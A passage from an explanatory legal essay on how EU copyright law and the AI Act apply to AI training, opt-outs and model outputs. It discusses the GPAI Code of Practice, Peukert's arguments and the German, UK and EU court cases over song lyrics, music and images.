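The practical value of this concession depends on whether such protocols emerge. Either a standards body must have adopted them, or they must be technically workable, widely used and generally agreed in talks at EU level. The Commission opened a consultation on opt-out protocols in 2025, as Peukert mentions in the Tokyo slides.

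Rightholders lost more protection where a company obtains datasets from others. The second draft required signatories to check the copyright position before they signed a contract for such data. Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code* describes how the next draft reduced this to reasonable efforts to find out whether the collector's crawlers had obeyed robots.txt. After criticism from all sides, the final text dropped the duty and states only that copyright law still applies. This change and the LAION gap that Quintais identified leave signatories with few duties for finished datasets, although they have detailed duties for crawlers they run or hire.

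Measure 1.4 concerns outputs, and the chairs changed it in every draft. The first draft covered whole AI systems, such as chatbots. COMMUNIA feared that companies would have to filter all outputs for similarity to protected works, which could put free expression at risk. The second draft applied the measure to the underlying model instead, and the third replaced similarity with memorisation, a model's capacity to reproduce parts of its training data. Peukert had discussed a paper on this subject with two researchers in November 2024. He later had doubts, because memorisation is a technical term without a legal definition.

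The final version requires "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" against outputs that infringe copyright by reproducing training content. Each company can choose its own methods, so the rule is flexible but hard to check. Signatories must also forbid infringing uses in their terms. For open-source models, a warning in the documentation is enough, since a free licence could not contain such a ban.

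Under Measure 1.5, a signatory must name a contact point for rightholders and accept electronic complaints that it has broken the Code. It must handle these complaints diligently and within a reasonable time, unless they are clearly unfounded or repeat an earlier complaint. In the example, the cookery site's owner could complain if the server logs showed that the crawler had ignored the file.

### Objections from both sides

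*Generative AI code contradicts copyright law, industry says* (Kroet, 2025), a Euronews article, reports that fifteen European rightholder organisations criticised the draft Code in January 2025. They feared that it would undercut existing law. The final text addresses this concern in its opening recitals, which state that following the Code does not amount to complying with copyright law. Compliance remains a matter for the courts. Signatories must also check national law before they copy anything. This protects rightholders from losing their claims through a voluntary document, but gives companies that sign only limited legal certainty.

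COMMUNIA also complained that the final version had abandoned all commitments to public disclosure. This is true of the copyright policy, but the Code requires signatories to make information about their crawlers public. The Tokyo slides describe this "real-time, public transparency" as one of the Code's core commitments.

The companies' objections came mostly after publication. Meta refused to sign because it thought the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Google signed but warned that departures from EU copyright law could slow AI development in Europe. Elon Musk's xAI called the copyright provisions an overreach and accepted only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission did not revise the text in response, and confirmed the Code as adequate on 1 August 2025, a day before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply.

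### Signatories and enforcement

On the same day, the Commission announced 26 signatories, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI (Kroet (2025)). A September 2026 version of the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic and the French company Mistral AI, and separately notes that xAI signed only part of the code. Of the eight technology companies in Peukert's diary, only Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI are on the list.

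Companies that don't sign the Code still have to obey the AI Act. They must explain to the Commission's AI Office how their own measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code, and they may receive more requests for information. For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they keep their commitments.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It appears not to have fined any provider over the copyright duties so far. Much of the visible work takes place in a taskforce of signatories that the AI Office chairs. Its second meeting dealt with ways to reduce copyright risks in outputs, according to Digital Watch's *EU advances AI copyright safeguards through GPAI taskforce discussions*. At the fourth, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office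 went through the duty to publish information about crawlers and opt-outs (CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*).

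## What does he think copyright law allows AI companies to do, and do the courts agree?

Peukert thinks that AI companies may copy protected works in the EU to train their models, as long as they respect opt-outs. He thinks they may then offer the models if they take adequate precautions against infringing outputs. German courts largely agree with him about training. On the model and its outputs, Munich Regional Court I has twice decided against the AI company, and the EU's Court of Justice has yet to rule.

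### One reading for two laws

In *The relationship between the AI Act and EU copyright law*, a lecture he gave in Kraków in April, Peukert (2026) argued that courts should interpret EU copyright law consistently with the AI Act. The two laws overlap in scope, and the AI Act refers expressly to copyright. He also thinks both laws are meant to strike a fair balance between a high level of copyright protection and promoting innovative AI. Article 7 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires the EU to keep its policies consistent, and the Court of Justice often reads different EU laws in light of each other.

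He names the main objection himself, which is that copyright law and AI law are different things, as he had stressed in 2024.

The call for consistency is reasonable, but it does not tell a court which law should give way. A judge could just as well read the AI Act in light of strict copyright. One of the judgments Peukert cites, *Commission v Poland* (2025), is about a national constitutional court that rejected the primacy of EU law, which is a long way from song texts. His argument therefore depends on what the AI Act contains on each disputed point. He draws four conclusions from it:

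- **Training:** it can fall under the TDM exception.
- **Opt-outs:** only technical protocols that crawlers can read count as "machine-readable".
- **The model:** it is not an infringing copy of its training content.
- **Outputs:** the provider is liable only if it fails to take adequate preventive measures.

### Copying a song text for training

The German pop song "Atemlos durch die Nacht" ("Breathless through the Night") can illustrate all four. Kristina Bach wrote it, and Helene Fischer made it a hit. GEMA, the German collecting society for composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs, including this one. Munich Regional Court I ruled largely in GEMA's favour on 11 November 2025.

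Before training, a developer collects text from the internet and converts it into a suitable format. If one of the pages contains the song text, the developer copies it. The text and data mining (TDM) exception covers this copy only if it serves an analysis that generates information, such as patterns and correlations, and the developer may keep it only as long as the analysis requires.

Peukert lists three doubts about whether this exception covers generative AI. Training might not be "analysis" in the required sense, and the legislature may not have had such models in mind in 2019. The exception must also pass the "three-step test" of international copyright law, which allows exceptions only in special cases that do not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm its author.

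He bases his answer on the AI Act. The duty to respect opt-outs in Article 53(1)(c) would make little sense if training could never fall under the text and data mining (TDM) exception. Recital 105, in the Act's explanatory preamble, also describes TDM as a technique for developing AI models. This is good evidence of how the EU legislature understands its own exception, although a later law cannot simply rewrite an earlier one.

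Peukert's view that the exception covers training in principle is the best supported of his four conclusions. Most German legal scholars now agree with it, according to Politik & Kultur's *KI und das Urheberrecht*. The collecting society VG Wort names Matthias Leistner as a supporter of this view and Tim Dornis as an opponent. In December 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Hamburg applied the exception to LAION's image dataset. The Munich court also accepts the exception for copies that a developer needs to assemble its training data.

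### Which opt-outs count?

If the website with the song text forbids AI training in a sentence in its terms of use, Peukert does not consider that a machine-readable opt-out. He bases this on the Code of Practice's rule on robots.txt and similar protocols.

The practical argument for this is that a crawler visits millions of websites, and a ban may appear on any page, in any language and in any wording. But the Code is weak evidence of what the directive means, because it is voluntary and leaves copyright law unaffected. Peukert also co-chaired the group that wrote the rule he cites.

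The AI Act also contains an argument against him. Article 53(1)(c) requires providers to identify opt-outs "including through state-of-the-art technologies", and current language models can read an opt-out written as a sentence in the terms of use. The Hamburg Regional Court used this argument in the LAION case in 2024, when it leaned towards accepting opt-outs in ordinary language. The higher court was stricter about the notice in that case, but it judged the notice by the technology of 2021, when LAION copied the photograph, so its decision leaves open whether a plain sentence can be enough.

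In its later case against the music generator Suno, GEMA relied on an opt-out for its whole repertoire, which it had put in the legal notice of its own website. Suno had taken the recordings from YouTube. It argued that its collection process could not find the notice, and that the notice was not linked to any particular song. GEMA also pointed to YouTube's robots.txt file and terms of use, and to the "rolling cipher", a technical barrier against downloads, which Suno had circumvented.

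### Is the song inside the model?

A trained model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters. Training may have adjusted them so that, after the opening words of "Atemlos", the model assigns a very high probability to the next words of the original, and so on through the text. This is called memorisation, even though the parameters do not contain the lyrics as a file.

GEMA showed that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of song lyrics when asked simple questions, such as what the text of a song was. The Munich court compared these answers with the originals, which had been in the training data. The lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence, so the court concluded that the models contained them. According to Dornis, Ginsburg and Lucchi (2026) in *GEMA v. OpenAI (Munich I Regional Court, 2025)*, the court found that training had created copies inside the models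 and that the text and data mining (TDM) exceptions did not cover them. These exceptions allow copying in preparation for an analysis, but in the court's view a memorised song goes beyond that.

Peukert criticised the judgment in "Vervielfältigung im KI-Modell?" ("Reproduction in the AI Model?"), an article in the copyright journal ZUM. In lectures in Tokyo and Kraków he outlined two arguments against treating the model as a copy. The technical argument is that a model does not store its training data but only represents them in its parameters.

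The other argument comes from the AI Act, which allows companies to put models on the market even if they trained them on unlicensed content. For instance, providers must publish a training summary that lists large databases and describes other sources. If every such model were an infringing copy, the Act would regulate products that copyright law bans.

Peukert's argument from the AI Act does not establish his conclusion. The court objected to works that a model has memorised and can reproduce, but it did not hold that every model trained on protected works is a copy of them. A company can therefore obey both the AI Act and copyright law if it prevents memorisation or obtains a licence. A duty to disclose sources also does not imply that their use was lawful. Peukert's concern is still understandable, because a court order over a few songs may force a company to change or withdraw a whole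 model.

The technical argument is stronger, and other scholars share its conclusion. ITSL's *KI und Urheberrecht*, a white paper by scholars in Zurich and Basel, gives a related reason under Swiss law. Copyright in principle concerns copies that let people see or hear a work, and people can't read a song in a model's parameters. Prompts can sometimes extract a work, but this differs from opening a saved file.

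The Munich court replied to similar objections in *GEMA v Suno* on 31 July 2026 (LG München I, 2026). The case concerned six pieces of music, including the tune of "Atemlos". GEMA's staff and lawyers had entered the original lyrics, the title and a broad style such as "Schlager", a type of German pop. They entered the prompt for "Atemlos" 176 times and presented the output that most clearly showed the similarity.

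Suno objected that GEMA had provoked the result and that the lyrics largely determined the tune. The court disagreed because the same lyrics can have many melodies, and repeating a prompt does not steer the model towards one of them. GEMA can fairly be criticised for selecting a single output, since this may make memorisation look more reliable than it is. But the selection does not explain where a recognisable melody came from, and Suno did not claim that it arose by chance.

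The court then explained why a memorised tune is legally a copy:

1. EU law covers copies "in any form", so the technology does not matter.
2. An MP3 file also leaves out part of the original sound, and is still a copy.
3. The information may be scattered, as in some JPEG image files.
4. People need not be able to perceive the copy directly. It is enough that a device, here the music generator, can make it audible.

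Suno argued that its parameters could not hold even one per cent of the training data. The court found this irrelevant because the case concerned six songs.

The court could draw on earlier scholarship, and cites Pesch and Böhme, who had made the comparison with JPEG files in 2023 and accept that a copy exists even if only someone with full access to the parameters could extract the work. Sesing-Wagenpfeil describes a memorised work as a path that training has marked out strongly enough in the model. The court notes that Benjamin Raue disagrees on the question of access. It addresses the claim that a model stores nothing, but does not cite Peukert in this part of the judgment or discuss his argument from the AI Act.

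The court has the better argument on memorisation. If a company can get a recognisable song out of a model with a simple prompt, it seems artificial to deny that the model contains the song in some form. The result also fits Peukert's own theory of the work, though he might disagree, because under that theory judges compare objects instead of looking for an abstract core. That comparison is difficult here because a set of parameters does not resemble a song until somebody runs the model.

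Peukert can cite one important judgment in his favour. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London held in November 2025 that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" under British law because it did not store the photographs. But Getty had argued that the model was infringing because its developer had copied the photographs during training, not that the model contained them. The judge therefore did not have to decide the question that GEMA put to the Munich court.

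### Who is liable for the output?

When a user asks for the lyrics of "Atemlos" and the chatbot prints them, the output is a new copy. Peukert accepts that a recognisable work in an output can be a copy if the work was in the training data, but he disputes that the provider should be fully liable for it.

In *GEMA v OpenAI*, the court held OpenAI directly liable. OpenAI had chosen the training data, trained the models and operated them, while the users had only asked simple questions. Peukert prefers limited, indirect liability for insufficient safeguards, which he set out in a 2026 paper. In Kraków he linked this form of liability to the Code's measure on outputs.

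If a company has a good filter and one song still gets through, GEMA can obtain an order against the company under the Munich approach, but under Peukert's it would first have to show that the filter was inadequate. His rule would give companies a reason to invest in safeguards, but authors would bear the remaining risk.

His approach resembles the law on internet platforms, which he knows well. Under that law, a video platform is not automatically liable for everything its users upload. The comparison is weak for "Atemlos", however, because a chatbot user supplies only a question, and the lyrics come from the company's model.

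It works better if the user supplies the protected material, for example by pasting in a text and asking for a slightly altered version. The Wolters Kluwer legal blog post *Copyright Infringements in Output of Generative AI* cites two Court of Justice rulings on online recording services to argue that users are primarily liable if the output is based significantly and purposefully on their input.

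Suno tried a defence close to Peukert's position. It pointed to its filters for lyrics, restrictions on artists' names, complaints procedure and terms prohibiting infringement. The court still ordered it to stop copying the altered versions of the six pieces and communicating them to the public. The case is an imperfect test of his theory because GEMA claimed that Suno introduced the safeguards only after the lawsuit began. GEMA also limited its claim to the music, so Suno could not blame users for typing in the protected part.

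Some questions about outputs remain open even if the provider is liable. Peukert asked in Tokyo whether an answer that only one user sees reaches "the public", and whether exceptions for quotation, private copying or parody might apply. In *Suno*, GEMA lost on one form of communication to the public but won on an alternative claim.

Both Munich cases may still be open. An appeal in *GEMA v OpenAI* went to the Higher Regional Court of Munich, which does not appear to have ruled yet. In *Suno*, the court made each ban provisionally enforceable if GEMA provides security of 150,000 euros for it, a usual step when the losing side can still appeal.

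### The case before the Court of Justice

Only the Court of Justice can settle these questions for the whole EU. In *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian press publisher objects that Google's chatbot reproduced parts of its online articles. The Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice about the chatbot's answers, and also whether training involves copying and whether the text and data mining exception covers it.

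Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court, has given his opinion that the questions about training are inadmissible. His opinion does not bind the judges, and his remarks on training carry even less weight than usual because they address questions he thinks the Court should not answer. If the judges agree with him, the ruling will cover the chatbot's answers and leave the dispute about training to a later case. The Court usually gives its judgment several months after such an opinion.

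### Training outside the EU

Companies train many large models in the United States. Copyright is territorial, so EU copyright law normally applies only to copying within the EU. A company could therefore train a model abroad and offer it in Europe.

Under Recital 106 of the AI Act, any provider that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market should have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, wherever it trains the model. The aim is to prevent companies from gaining an advantage through lower copyright standards abroad. *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (Quintais, 2025) notes that the Act leaves much room for interpretation on copyright.

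In 2024 Peukert distinguished a "minimalist" reading, which leaves training abroad to foreign copyright law, from a "maximalist" reading, which in effect applies EU standards wherever the training happens. In Kraków he asked whether the recital is a valid argument for applying EU copyright law to copying in other countries, and left the question open.

The question is difficult for Peukert's general theory because, if courts should read copyright law in light of the AI Act when this helps providers, they need a reason not to do so when it burdens them. The best reason is that recitals explain a law but cannot create duties by themselves, and that territoriality is firmly established. But Peukert also relies on a recital when he argues that training can fall under the TDM exception. He can answer that the binding text of Article 53 supports him there, while the words "regardless of the jurisdiction"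 appear only in the recitals.

In *Suno*, the Munich court found another way to restrict training abroad. Suno had copied the songs in the United States, and both sides argued about that copying under American law. Suno invoked fair use, which permits some copying without consent, and cited two US rulings in which courts had described AI training as highly transformative. The Munich court still prohibited Suno from copying the six pieces in the United States to train its music generator.

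The court based its jurisdiction on a special rule that lets collecting societies bring all their claims against one infringer before a single court. When the legislature planned the rule in 1962, its example was an event organiser who travelled from town to town. The court extended the rule to an American company with servers on two continents. This does not settle the dispute about recital 106, because the court did not have to apply EU copyright law to training in the United States. An individual songwriter cannot use the rule, and the court noted that a state may enforce judgments on foreign territory only with the other state's consent.

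### Reform proposals

The European Parliament's *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* led to a 2026 resolution that calls for new rules but does not create any. Authors often cannot tell whether a company used their work. Under one proposal, if a provider is not fully transparent, the law would presume that it used the work unless the provider proves otherwise. This would have changed little in the two Munich cases, where the works were known to be in the training data, but it would help authors whose works do not reappear in outputs.

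Parliament also proposes collective licences for each sector. A collecting society could license the works of authors who are not its members, unless they opt out. Authors who don't opt out would be paid, whereas the TDM exception lets companies use their works for free.

Peukert presented both ideas in Tokyo, together with a statutory claim to remuneration, under which authors would be paid for the use but could not forbid it. He did not say which of the three he prefers. VG Wort cites a German author, Pukas, who would combine such a claim with abolishing the opt-out for AI training. The claim to remuneration probably fits Peukert's general approach best, because it would not give authors another power to forbid uses.
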